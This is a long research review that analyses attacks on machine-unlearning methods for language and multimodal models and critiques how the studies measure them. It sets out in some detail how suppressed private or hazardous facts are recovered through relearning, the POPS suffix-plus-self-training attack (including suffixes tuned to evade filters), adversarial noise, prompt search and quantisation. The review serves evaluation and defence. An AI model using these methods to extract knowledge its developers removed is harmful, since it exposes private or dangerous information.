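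If an unlearned answer returns after further training, what that proves depends on the training data. If the data contain Lena Forsberg's address, the model may be learning it again. If the data are the unlearned model's own outputs, they add no information the model didn't already have, although some of those outputs will be correct by chance. Data unrelated to her don't contain the address, so if it comes back after training on them, it was probably still in the weights.

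### Why a small update can be enough

Unlearning adds a change to the original weights, and further training adds another:

new weights = original weights + change from unlearning + change from further training

Further training can bring back an answer by cancelling part of the change made by unlearning, even if the change it makes doesn't contain the answer. Suppose the original model gave "Oslo" a logit 3 higher than the next-best city, and unlearning lowered it by 5, so that it trailed by 2. If further training cancels half of that drop, "Oslo" leads by 0.5 and the model outputs it again.

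This works only if unlearning left the fact in place. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude from a survey of text-only methods that gradient ascent usually leaves it there. Gradient ascent moves the model to a new set of weights rather than reversing the original training, and most of the model's internal representations stay intact. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds that unlearning mostly alters the dominant components of those representations, which further training easily restores. Changes to the minor components were harder to reverse.

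A model may also forget the phrasing of an answer more thoroughly than the fact it contains. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that during unlearning, the loss rose more on the standard phrasing of TOFU answers than on the fictitious authors' names.

For example, suppose the original model gives the words "She lives in" a probability of 0.9, followed by "Oslo" with a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.81. If unlearning lowers the first probability to 0.01 and the second to 0.5, the whole answer falls to 0.005 and looks forgotten. Training on sentences about where other people live could bring the phrasing back to 0.9. The answer would then have a probability of 0.45, even though the training data never mentioned Oslo.

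Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, produced a similar effect under controlled conditions. They had a text-only model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on parts of the lists that stopped at "Anthony". The loss on "Mark" also fell, although the training text no longer contained that name after "Anthony". The model produced the pair in all 100 tests after 17 training steps when the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, but never produced it when it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the association between them.

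### Training on the forgotten answers

Lin and colleagues made a model forget the names of three celebrities and keep those of seven others. They also trained the unlearned models on photos of the three, using between 1 and 100 per cent of the forget set. With 400 training photos per person, 1 per cent is about 12 photos.

The table gives forgetting scores, where 100 means the model never names a forgotten person. The figures in brackets are its accuracy on the people it was not meant to forget. RAZOR edits selected layers of the vision encoder, and UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its original outputs, but with lower scores for the words to be forgotten.

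| Method | No further training | 1% of forget set | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 95.67 (21.29) | 13.00 (82.00) | 3.33 (89.43) | 3.00 (59.71) | 3.00 (35.71) |
| RAZOR | 94.00 (40.29) | 21.67 (82.71) | 10.00 (86.00) | 5.00 (20.57) | 5.00 (1.71) |
| UNDIAL | 99.67 (2.71) | 85.33 (64.86) | 80.67 (71.00) | 3.67 (65.86) | 4.67 (43.00) |
| HFRU | 99.67 (99.14) | 84.33 (99.86) | 92.00 (99.43) | 3.33 (47.00) | 1.33 (21.86) |
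| MMUnlearner | 100.00 (86.86) | 99.67 (85.86) | 100.00 (98.00) | 54.67 (87.86) | 15.67 (31.86) |

After further training on 1 per cent of the forget set, SLUG's score fell by 86 per cent. MMUnlearner was the most resistant. Lin and colleagues say that it weakened significantly only with half the forget set, but their full results show a large drop with a quarter.

The training answers came from the original model, which could still name the three people, so the training partly taught the names again. After training on 1 per cent, SLUG's model named the forgotten people in 87 per cent of their photos, compared with 77 per cent for the original model. It had therefore probably learned new information as well as recovering what it knew before. An attacker without the original model could label photos of famous people by hand.

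The people the model was still supposed to name provide better evidence. SLUG had accidentally damaged the model's ability to name them, and training on about 12 photos of other people raised accuracy on them from 21 to 82 per cent, roughly the original model's level. Those photos could not have taught the model seven names that weren't in the training data. The names must have survived in the weights, and the training made them available again. The forgotten names may well have returned in the same way, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the training recovered them or taught them again.

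UNDIAL's model responded differently to the same small amount of training. Its accuracy on the people it was meant to remember rose from 3 to 65 per cent, but it named the people it was meant to forget in only 15 per cent of their photos. The training therefore repaired much of the general damage but left most of the intended forgetting in place.

The results for larger shares of the forget set are less informative. A quarter of the set is about 100 labelled photos per person, which might be enough to teach these faces to a model never trained on them. Lin and colleagues didn't train such a model for comparison. Accuracy on the people the model was meant to still recognize also collapsed for several methods, as expected if a model trained on only three people starts to identify others as one of those three.

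Text-only models also relearn forgotten answers when trained on them. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models that had unlearned TOFU authors through gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training regained the answers quickly, and faster than a model trained only on the retain set learned them. Newer methods are also vulnerable. *BLADE* (2026) reports that one pass of training on the forget set weakened the unlearning from both its own method and a recent competitor. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) predicts the same weakness in MLLMs that have unlearned a tendency to describe things that aren't in the picture.

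### Training on the model's own outputs

The attack in *POPS* (Prompt-Optimized Parameter Shaking) assumes that the attacker has the unlearned model but neither the original model nor the forgotten answers. The attacker first searches for text that makes the model more likely to reveal information, then trains the model on its own outputs.

The attacker starts with people who were not forgotten and whose details are known. In the main experiments, this meant 50 picture questions with their answers. The attacker trains a copy of the unlearned model on these people and then makes the copy unlearn them. This produces a practice model with forgotten answers that the attacker can check. On the practice model, the attacker tunes a suffix, a short text added to the end of each question, to minimise

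suffix loss = average of −log P(answer | image, question + suffix) + γ × perplexity of the suffix

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and γ is the weight on perplexity. The second term favours suffixes that read like ordinary language, which a filter is less likely to detect.

The attacker then adds several such suffixes to questions for the real unlearned model and keeps the answer with the lowest perplexity, assuming that a recovered memory produces more fluent text than a failed attempt. Finally, the attacker pairs the collected answers with pictures and trains the model on them. This training uses a LoRA adapter in the language model, with about 0.1 per cent as many weights as the whole model, and penalises changes in the model's behaviour on people who were not forgotten.

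The researchers call this grey-box access because the attacker doesn't know how the model was unlearned. But tuning the suffix requires gradients, so in practice the attacker needs the weights or a service that gives equivalent access.

Most experiments used MLLMU-Bench with 10 per cent of its invented people in the forget set. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B after gradient ascent, on reworded questions and new pictures of the forgotten people:

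| Score | Original model | Unlearned | Suffix only | Suffix and training | Trained on the true answers | Recovery rate of the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, % | 43.52 | 40.20 | 42.50 | 42.90 | 43.05 | 81% |
| Fill-in-the-blank, % | 25.73 | 14.51 | 17.65 | 18.20 | 23.78 | 33% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.516 | 0.387 | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.492 | 57% |
| Factuality, 1 to 10 | 5.20 | 3.83 | 4.56 | 4.72 | 5.24 | 65% |

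On this model, the suffix accounts for 2.3 of the 2.7 points gained in multiple-choice accuracy and 3.1 of the 3.7 points gained in fill-in-the-blank accuracy. The suffix's gains required no change to the unlearned model, so they are evidence about prompting rather than relearning.

Training mattered more on the other three models tested. Multiple-choice accuracy on InternVL3-9B rose from 40.9 to 42.3 per cent with the suffix and to 43.8 with training. On Qwen-VL-Chat-7B it rose from 42.5 to 43.7 and then to 44.6, and on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision from 41.8 to 43.1 and then to 44.2. These gains are small but unlikely to be due to chance, because each figure is an average over five runs that usually differed by only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

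Training a model on its own outputs can improve its answers, even though it adds no information. If the suffix draws out the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, training can make the right one more likely next time, but it can also entrench mistakes. *POPS* doesn't report how many of the collected answers were correct.

### What the 82 per cent measures

The headline result is a recovery rate of 82 per cent, which the researchers describe as near-complete. It refers only to multiple-choice accuracy, where unlearning had caused a loss of 3.3 points and the attack restored 2.7. (The unrounded scores give 81 per cent.)

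With four options, a model that guesses scores 25 per cent. The original model scored 18.5 points above that and the model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 15.2 points above it, so the unlearned model still had 82 per cent of the original's margin over guessing before any attack. The appendix to *POPS* describes multiple choice as the least sensitive of its measures.

Fill-in-the-blank accuracy comes closer to measuring whether a private fact has leaked, and POPS restored only a third of what was lost there. Training on the true answers, which serves as an upper limit for POPS, restored 83 per cent. On multiple-choice questions, the same training restored 86 per cent of the lost accuracy, barely more than POPS did, but this comparison can be misleading because there was little accuracy to recover.

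The figures for people the model was supposed to remember raise another doubt. Unlearning had lowered fill-in-the-blank accuracy on them from 28.44 to 20.57 per cent, and POPS raised it to 23.48, recovering 37 per cent of the loss, slightly more than for the forgotten people. The recovered share was also larger for the people to be remembered under gradient difference (34 per cent compared with 26) and KL minimisation, which is gradient ascent with a penalty on drift from the original model (21 per cent compared with 6).

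The comparison is not entirely fair, because the attacker tuned the suffix on people who were not forgotten. Factuality also shows the opposite pattern, since a larger share of the loss was restored for the forgotten people under all three methods. Still, much of the effect looks like general repair of a damaged model, so, as with SUA's noise, it is unclear how many of the new correct answers are guesses.

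The recovery rate also varies greatly with the benchmark. *POPS* reports accuracy on CLEAR, where the task is mainly to recognise names, and on UnLOK-VQA. From those figures, the share of lost accuracy that the attack restored is as follows, in per cent:

| Unlearning method | MLLMU-Bench | CLEAR | UnLOK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 81 | 17 | 45 |
| Gradient difference | 59 | 12 | 41 |
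| KL minimisation | 39 | 7 | 35 |
| NPO | 47 | 30 | 25 |
| Instruction not to answer | 22 | 18 | 53 |

The headline figure is the highest rate in the table. The researchers attribute the differences between benchmarks to how many personal details each contains, and say that unlearning removed the most from MLLMU-Bench. Their own figures contradict that last claim, since gradient ascent lowered the model's score by 3.3 points on MLLMU-Bench and by 13.2 on CLEAR.

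In the last row's method, the operator only instructs the model to withhold private information. The weights don't change, so every fact is still there, yet POPS restored only 18 to 53 per cent of the lost accuracy. A low recovery rate under this attack is therefore weak evidence that an unlearning method has removed anything.

### Scores above the original model

The researchers also tested POPS on unlearning methods designed for multimodal models. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 42.0 per cent on multiple-choice questions. Its score fell to 37.6 per cent after MANU pruned neurons and rose to 43.7 per cent after POPS, which would be a recovery rate of 139 per cent.

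*POPS* takes this as proof that MANU's pruning is fully reversible. But an attack can't recover more than unlearning took away, so at least some of the gain has another source. In the same series of tests, models unlearned with gradient ascent and KL minimisation also gained more than they had lost, ending at 42.9 and 46.9 per cent respectively. The KL minimisation model had lost only 1.6 points in unlearning and gained 6.5 from the attack.

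The suffix and the training may have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. For MANU, though, accuracy on the people to keep fell from 44.3 to 41.3 per cent, which a general improvement wouldn't explain. Running POPS on the original model would help test this, and any rise in its score should be subtracted from the recovery claimed for the unlearned models. The researchers don't report this test or one on a retain-only model. MANU also may not have made the model forget much, because the model's ROUGE-L score on the forget set was 0.457 both before and after pruning.

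The results for MultiDelete, which trains a model to separate pictures from the text that belongs to them, are easier to interpret. It lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 31.4 per cent, and POPS raised it to 38.8 per cent, still below the original score. When the researchers applied MultiDelete more aggressively, ROUGE-L fell to 0.014, and the attack raised it to 0.197. Some of the increase in ROUGE-L may come from the return of ordinary phrasing, as it did for SUA, but the gain in multiple-choice accuracy can't.

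More aggressive gradient ascent stopped the attack. After a second pass over the forget set, accuracy on the forgotten people fell to 32.2 per cent, and the POPS attack lowered it further, to 28.2 per cent. By then, accuracy on the people the model was meant to remember had dropped to 26.9 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the model was of little use.

### The attack without pictures

The researchers tested whether the attack depends on pictures by leaving them out both when tuning the suffix and when training the model. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 39.2 to 33.1 per cent, while the full attack raised it to 42.9 per cent. They conclude that the visual route is essential.

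The difference is large, but it doesn't show where the facts are stored. The text-only version of the attack lowered the model's accuracy, although ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 0.436 to 0.447. Accuracy may have fallen because the attacker prepared the suffix and the add-on for questions without pictures, then used them on a test with pictures. A fairer comparison would test each version of the attack on both kinds of question.

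Other parts of the experiment suggest that the language model holds at least some of the facts. The training step left the vision encoder and the projector unchanged. The attack also raised the score on the fill-in-the-blank test, which gives the model only a name.

### Training on unrelated data

Lin and colleagues trained their unlearned models on up to 1,000 images from PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches unrelated to the ten celebrities. The answers were again generated by the original model. They conclude that such training mainly harms what the model should keep and does not restore what it forgot.

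This conclusion holds for HFRU and MMUnlearner, the two methods that had produced the most forgetting. Their models named a forgotten person in at most one of 300 photos, whatever the number of training pictures. But the full results contradict it for some other methods. After training on 200 unrelated pictures, UNDIAL's model named the forgotten people in 27 per cent of their photos, up from 0.33 per cent. The figure rose from 46 to 71 per cent for RMU and from 60 to 88 per cent for WGA. None of the training pictures showed these people, so the names must have been in the weights.

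With more pictures, the forgetting scores of these three methods rose again, but the damage also increased. After 1,000 pictures, UNDIAL's model named the people to keep in only 25 per cent of their photos, compared with 97 per cent after 200. Several other models scored 14.29 per cent on the people to keep, or one in seven, the score a model would get by giving all seven people the same name. A test with only the largest amount of training would have missed the recovery.

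Text-only experiments show more recovery, especially when the new data resemble the old. Hu and colleagues made models unlearn hazardous knowledge, then trained them on general public information about the same subjects. They had checked that this information contained no direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. One model had scored 5.92 originally and between 1 and 1.67 after unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO. After the extra training it scored between 5.08 and 5.20, regaining about 84 per cent of what it had lost. The grades partly reflect whether the model writes coherent and relevant text, so they overstate how much knowledge returned. In a stricter test on TOFU, Hu and colleagues counted how often a model gave a forgotten book title after training on other information about the same author. It did so more than 70 per cent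 of the time if the unlearning had been light, and less often the longer the unlearning had gone on.

Yoon and colleagues argue that recovery depends more on the form of the new training sentences than on their subject. They made Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn ten TOFU authors and tested whether it would give their full names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts about the same authors brought back no names. Training on questions that asked for the names of different authors brought the unlearned names back after a few updates.

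In an earlier benchmark, training on related text restored more unlearned knowledge than training on unrelated text, but Yoon and colleagues point out that the related datasets were also larger, so the models trained on them for more steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger in which training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions.

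The "Anthony Mark" experiment partly supports this view. Training on English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in only 9 per cent of tests, the same rate as gibberish.

*POPS* fits it less well. Direct training on people who were not forgotten used questions of the same form as those about the forgotten people. This should have worked well, according to Yoon and colleagues, but it raised multiple-choice accuracy only from 40.2 to 40.6 per cent and hardly changed ROUGE-L. This may be partly because multiple-choice questions have little fixed phrasing to restore.

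Training on unrelated data doesn't always restore unlearned knowledge in text-only models either. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge still scored well below their original levels after further training on Wikitext, a collection of encyclopedia articles.

### Compressing the weights

Forgotten answers can return even without further training, when a model is compressed. Developers often compress models by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values. If those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5, so the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

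*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested this on text-only models, using unlearning methods that also try to preserve general performance. On average, the models still had 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83 per cent after 4-bit compression. Plain gradient ascent seemed to withstand compression only because it had ruined the model.

Recovering answers by rounding the weights is stronger evidence of suppression than most relearning experiments provide, because rounding uses no examples and so can't teach the model an answer or how to phrase one. It can also happen without an attacker, since a developer might test an unlearned model at full precision, find nothing wrong and then release a compressed version that gives the answers.

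The multimodal experiments haven't covered this risk. Neither *POPS* nor Lin and colleagues compressed their unlearned models. The more recent *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests its method with adversarial prompts, questions written into images and repeated sampling, none of which changes the weights.

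## How to tell removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge

If an attack gets an unlearned model to say that Lena Forsberg lives in Oslo, the fact may still be in the weights, or the model may have reached the right city some other way. To find out, researchers can run the same attack on a retain-only model, which never learned where she lives. The answer is evidence of suppression only if the retain-only model gives it less often.

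### Other sources of a correct answer

Some answers are easy to guess. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a retain-only model filled in 12.50 per cent of the blanks exactly right for people who were not in its training data, and a model trained on those people got 13.54 per cent. Both figures fit a test of 96 sentences, which would mean 12 and 13 correct answers. On multiple-choice questions with new wording and new pictures, the retain-only model scored higher than the trained one, at 40.41 per cent against 27.35 per cent.

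Clues in the portrait can also help if the invented profiles suit the faces. For example, a person's apparent age suggests their decade of birth.

The attacker may also supply the answer. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) attacks text-only models with a second language model that writes prompts. A judge model grades how much each response reveals, and the attacking model rewrites the best prompts, trying up to 4,220 for each question. The attacking model has access to the forgotten answer while it writes, so it can put hints in a prompt. Because the search keeps the highest-scoring prompts, it favours hints unless something filters them out.

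Even without hints, a long search can succeed by chance. On 100 multiple-choice questions about biological hazards, this attack raised the success rate against one refusal-trained model from 32 to 93 per cent. With four options, a model that knew nothing and guessed at random each time would pick the right one at least once in ten prompts 94 per cent of the time. Rybak and colleagues argue that if a model has forgotten information, no attacker should be able to recover it reliably through prompts alone. This is reasonable if the attacker doesn't know the answer and must commit to one response, but not if they know it and can stop at the first correct response. Luck is a less likely explanation for their results on open-ended questions about TOFU authors, where the attack succeeded in 8 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the unlearning method.

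Finally, an attack may repair general damage. If a model that responded with dashes starts answering normally again, some of its guesses will be right.

### The same attack on two models

Suppose researchers ask 400 questions about forgotten people and count the correct answers:

| Model | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 | 248 |
| Unlearned | 20 | 120 |
| Retain-only | 48 | 88 |

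The usual recovery rate is (120 − 20) / (240 − 20), or 45 per cent. But the attack also gets 88 correct answers from a model that never learned the facts, so only the other 32 are evidence that facts survived. A rate that takes the control into account is

(unlearned − retain-only) / (original − retain-only), all under attack

which here is 32 / 160, or 20 per cent. If the retain-only model had given 120 correct answers under attack, the rate would be zero, and the attack would provide no evidence of suppression.

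Comparing gains instead would overstate the effect, because the unlearned model started 28 correct answers below the retain-only model, which doesn't know the people. The attack adds 100 correct answers for the unlearned model and 40 for the retain-only one, but the unlearned model's first 28 only bring it up to where the retain-only model started.

The subject of the 32 extra answers also matters. Guessing is an unlikely explanation if they're mostly about street addresses, but if they're about hobbies, a retain-only model from another training run might have got them right too. Researchers should therefore train several retain-only models and report the results by type of fact.

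The attack has to be equally strong on both models. Noise optimised for the unlearned model may fail on the retain-only model simply because the weights are different, so it needs to be optimised separately for each model, with the same examples and number of steps.

This control still leaves a gap, because unlearning itself uses the forgotten answers. Gradient ascent trains the model against "Oslo", so an attacker may be able to identify the answer by looking for a city the model avoids unusually strongly. The retain-only model has no such trace. Researchers could check for this leak by applying the same unlearning method to the retain-only model and then attacking it.

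### SUA and POPS without the control

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *POPS* report an attack on a retain-only model.

The SUA results don't include how many of the 600 test questions a retain-only model would answer correctly with noise optimised for it. The unlearned model got 124 right. If the retain-only model got fewer than about 98, the difference would be larger than chance would normally produce, and the case for suppression would be strong.

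Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much this might matter. If a retain-only model in SUA's experiment had also filled in 12.5 per cent of the blanks correctly without any attack, it would have got 75 right. The unlearned model got 22 right without the noise and gained 102 with it, so about half of that gain would only have brought it up to the retain-only model's score. The two experiments used different training, so this comparison is only illustrative and can't be used to correct SUA's figures.

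*POPS* also tested ordinary prompts written by GPT-4o in place of the optimised suffix. The attack gained nothing from them, so added text alone doesn't explain the suffix's gain. But the attacker tuned the suffix on other people in the same benchmark, which might also help a model that never learned the forgotten facts.

Multiple-choice accuracy makes it hard to tell removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge. The unlearned model in *POPS* scored 40.2 per cent before the attack, almost exactly what Chen and colleagues' retain-only model scored on the same kind of test. If the two set-ups are comparable, the unlearned model already scored about the same as a model that had never learned the facts, and the attack's gain of 2.7 points might be an improvement in guessing.

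### SUA on a model that never learned the facts

Chen and colleagues ran the missing control for SUA as part of a larger comparison. They applied ten unlearning methods to a model trained on MLLMU-Bench, with 10 per cent of the invented people in the forget set. They tried 150 combinations of settings and, for each method, kept the version with the best average of forgetting and general usefulness. They then tested how well these versions resisted various attempts to recover the targeted knowledge.

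Input-side robustness measures resistance to changed inputs, with 1 as the best score. It is the average score from five tests: asking questions without the picture, writing the request into an image, adding prompts meant to overcome a refusal, replacing the picture with a similar one, and adding SUA's noise. The paper's appendix gives SUA's results separately. The last column shows them converted from resistance scores into the attack's success rate.

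| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Input-side robustness | SUA success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.631 | 71 |
| Retain-only | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.688 | 56 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.971 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.767 | 35 |
| KL minimisation | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.668 | 67 |
| RMU | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.664 | 71 |
| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.685 | 54 |
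| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.731 | 52 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.756 | 42 |
| MANU | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.658 | 71 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.676 | 67 |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.661 | 67 |

MIP-Editor finds chains of neurons that carry the target information through the layers and retrains only those neurons. SMFA trains an add-on to refuse, then removes the parts of the add-on that conflict with knowledge the model should keep.

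SUA succeeded on 56 per cent of the questions with a model that had never learned the answers, and less often with the models unlearned by gradient difference and NPO, the two methods that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Because the attack can succeed when there is no knowledge to recover, and did so more often than it succeeded on the unlearned models, this experiment gives no evidence that either method merely suppressed the facts.

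The test probably used only 48 questions, since every SUA result is a multiple of 1/48. If so, the attack succeeded on 34 questions with the fully trained model and 27 with the retain-only model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five methods at 67 or 71 per cent are in the same range as the trained model, so their excess over the retain-only model is just as uncertain.

These results don't refute SUA's original finding. Zhang and colleagues' original model filled in 56 per cent of the blanks before unlearning, while Chen and colleagues' trained model managed less than 14 per cent, so it had fewer facts to suppress. It's unclear why the retain-only model did so well under attack. Chen and colleagues don't say how they judged an answer correct, how the model scored on the same questions without noise, or whether the same people appeared in both halves of the data. Lenient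 grading, common answers and related facts could each have contributed. Whatever the reasons, the retain-only model answered correctly often enough that SUA's results can't be interpreted without this control.

### What the robustness scores measure

One reference model was trained on all the facts, and the other, the retain-only model, was trained on none of the facts to be forgotten. They differ by only 0.057 in input-side robustness, so successful unlearning should show up roughly within that range. SUA accounts for about half of the gap. On the test with replaced pictures, the retain-only model appeared slightly less robust than the model trained on all the facts.

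Four methods scored above the retain-only model. Gradient difference reached 0.767, but it can't contain fewer facts about these people than a model that never had any. The extra 0.079 must come from something else, such as a tendency to avoid the correct answers or a reduced ability to answer at all.

Gradient ascent shows this most clearly. It scored 0.971, and four of the five input attacks failed every time. But its utility was only 0.066, and it scored zero on six of seven general benchmarks. It also got every multiple-choice question about the people in MLLMU-Bench wrong, including questions about people it was meant to remember. An attacker can't recover knowledge from a model that can't answer anything. SMFA's model also scored zero on six general benchmarks, yet it came second when Chen and colleagues combined all the robustness tests.

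The damage can also be narrow. After unlearning with gradient difference, the model's score on MMBench, a general picture test, fell from 80 to 76 per cent. But its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented people it was meant to remember fell from 36.74 to 0.85 per cent. It apparently could no longer answer this type of question about anyone in the profiles. So although gradient difference had the best forgetting score of the ten methods, the model's 4.08 per cent accuracy on the people it was meant to forget is weak evidence that it forgot those people in particular.

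These problems also affect the overall ranking, for which Chen and colleagues average forgetting, utility and robustness into one score. The trained model, which hadn't unlearned anything, scored 0.622, ahead of three of the ten methods. Gradient difference and MIP-Editor tied for the best score, 0.647.

The gap between the reference models may be small either because the tests are insensitive or because the training taught the model too little for any test to find. The trained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.499, compared with 0.254 for the retain-only model, so it had learned something about them. Its poor results on fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions suggest that much of this learning didn't show in its answers.

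### Why a failed attack doesn't prove removal

An attack can fail because the fact is gone, but also because the attacker stopped searching too early or used the wrong kind of prompt, or because the model is too damaged to answer. For example, a model that doesn't reveal a fact when shown any portrait of a person may still reveal it when given the person's name.

Attacks also miss facts that a model still has. POPS recovered only part of the lost accuracy from models that had been told not to answer but whose weights were unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SUA failed on 29 per cent of the questions with a model that hadn't unlearned anything. The model may never have learned some of those facts well, but a failed attack can't distinguish them from facts that the noise didn't bring out.

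A failed attack is more informative if researchers know how many hidden facts the attack normally finds. They could measure this by hiding 100 known facts, for example by training a model to refuse questions about them, and then attacking that model. If the attack recovers 30 of these facts but none of 100 facts that another model was meant to unlearn, the second model probably doesn't hide many facts in the same way. It could still hide them in a way that this attack can't reach. Chen and colleagues therefore say that their tests can't establish that knowledge is irrecoverable under every possible attack.

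### How well the scores separate the models

Even a well-controlled attack is informative only if the score used to measure it is reliable. Chen and colleagues tested thirteen scores by training two groups of LLaVA-1.5-7B models. One group learned the facts from the original profiles, from reworded questions or from longer answers. The other trained without the facts, in some cases on false answers about the same people or on unrelated celebrity biographies. Each group used three datasets and five learning rates.

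The separation value measures how well each score separated the groups. It is the probability that, when one model is picked at random from each group, the score indicates more knowledge in the model that learned the facts, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means the score always gets this right, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

They also checked whether a verdict of successful unlearning held up when they compressed the unlearned models to 4 bits or trained them again on the forgotten facts. These are the results for seven of the scores:

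| Score | Separation | Stability under compression | Stability under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.604 | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.740 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 0.626 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.766 |
| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.896 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.921 |
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.950 |
| Answer probability | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.789 | 0.887 |
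| KS test | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.727 | 0.888 |

The truth ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with the probabilities of similar false ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of these ratios across all questions with the distribution in a retain-only model. Its value is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. If that gap occurs where 30 per cent of the ratios in one model and 85 per cent in the other fall below the same point, the value is 0.55.

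The KS test separates the groups almost perfectly, but it has an advantage because one group consists of models much like its reference. It also requires a retain-only model, which is usually unavailable for facts a model learned in its original training.

Fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice accuracy barely separate the groups. If each combination of data and learning rate produced one model, there were 15 in each group, and neither measure's separation can be reliably distinguished from 0.5. Their high stability is only weak evidence in their favor, because a measure that hardly changes with a model's knowledge will also hardly change when that knowledge returns. A measure with a separation of 0.5 and perfect stability would still get about 0.67 overall, not far below the 0.740 for multiple choice.

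SUA's main accuracy figures come from fill-in-the-blank tests, and the 82 per cent recovery rate in *POPS* comes from multiple-choice tests. The *POPS* result is more doubtful because its original and unlearned models differed by only 3.3 points. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, larger differences appeared between models for reasons unrelated to whether they had learned the facts.

This problem affects SUA's figures less. A separation value depends on both the score and how well the models learned the facts. If a model fills in 56 per cent of the blanks after training and a retain-only model would fill in about 12 per cent, the test separates them easily. But a model can still guess an exact match, so even with a better score, it is necessary to attack a retain-only model.

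BLEU ranked first overall, perhaps because a model trained on particular sentences reproduces more of their wording. But the separation test included no unlearned or attacked models, so it doesn't show how much BLEU and ROUGE-L can mislead when an attack restores a model's normal phrasing.

### Looking for facts in the internal states

A model may represent a fact internally without putting it in an answer. Probing looks for such facts in the hidden states. Researchers freeze the model, show it portraits of people whose details they know, and fit a simple formula that predicts, say, the city from the hidden state:

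predicted label = the label with the highest value in W × hidden state

Training changes only the table of numbers W. Chen and colleagues then test the probe on people who weren't in its training data, so it has to find a representation of "Oslo" that different residents share and can't succeed by memorising which face goes with which city. The formula is simple because a powerful probe might compute the answer itself.

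A probe can also pick up age, clothing or other clues that have nothing to do with memory. Chen and colleagues therefore call for two controls, the same probe on a retain-only model and a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels. If the probe on the unlearned model predicts the facts better than both controls, the model's hidden states still contain information about them. This doesn't show that the model uses the information or that a user could extract it.

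In practice the probes found almost nothing. On a scale where 1 means the probe recovers no facts, the retain-only model scored 0.984 at layer 16 and 0.993 at layer 24. The fully trained model scored 0.993 and 0.996, so the probe found no more in a model that had learned the facts. Similar scores for the unlearned models are therefore not evidence that the facts were removed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the probes distinguish poorly here and leave them out of their test of the scores. But they include the probes in the robustness results, where near-perfect scores for almost every model make all of them look safer.

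A test based on gradients measures how much one training step on an example would change the weights, on the assumption that examples from the training data change them less. After gradient difference, NPO and UNDIAL, this measure completely separated the forgotten examples from comparison examples. It separated them only partly in the retain-only model, which shouldn't have trained on either group. These three methods therefore clearly changed how the model responds to forgotten people. This shows that the unlearned models aren't equivalent to one that never saw the data, but not that they still contain anyone's address.

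### Relearning at the same pace

Researchers can also use relearning as a controlled test. They train the unlearned model and a retain-only model on the same examples, with the same number of steps and learning rate, and compare how fast the correct answers appear. If the unlearned model names Oslo after 10 steps and the retain-only model takes 100, the unlearned model probably still had some of the knowledge.

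The test is stronger if the training examples don't contain the answers to the test questions. Chen and colleagues describe a version that trains the model only on related information. For example, the model might be trained on Lena Forsberg's job and birthplace, then tested on where she lives. The retain-only model shows how often a model can infer such an answer from the other details.

Their results show why the starting point matters. The score they use falls as a model gets more answers right. For the model unlearned with gradient difference, it fell from about 0.90 before relearning, as calculated from their figures, to 0.772 afterwards. The retain-only model's score fell from about 0.77 to 0.760. The unlearned model changed far more but ended no better at answering than the retain-only model, so the larger change may not mean that hidden facts quickly returned. Training may instead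 have repaired its ability to answer, especially on the multiple-choice questions it had been getting almost entirely wrong.

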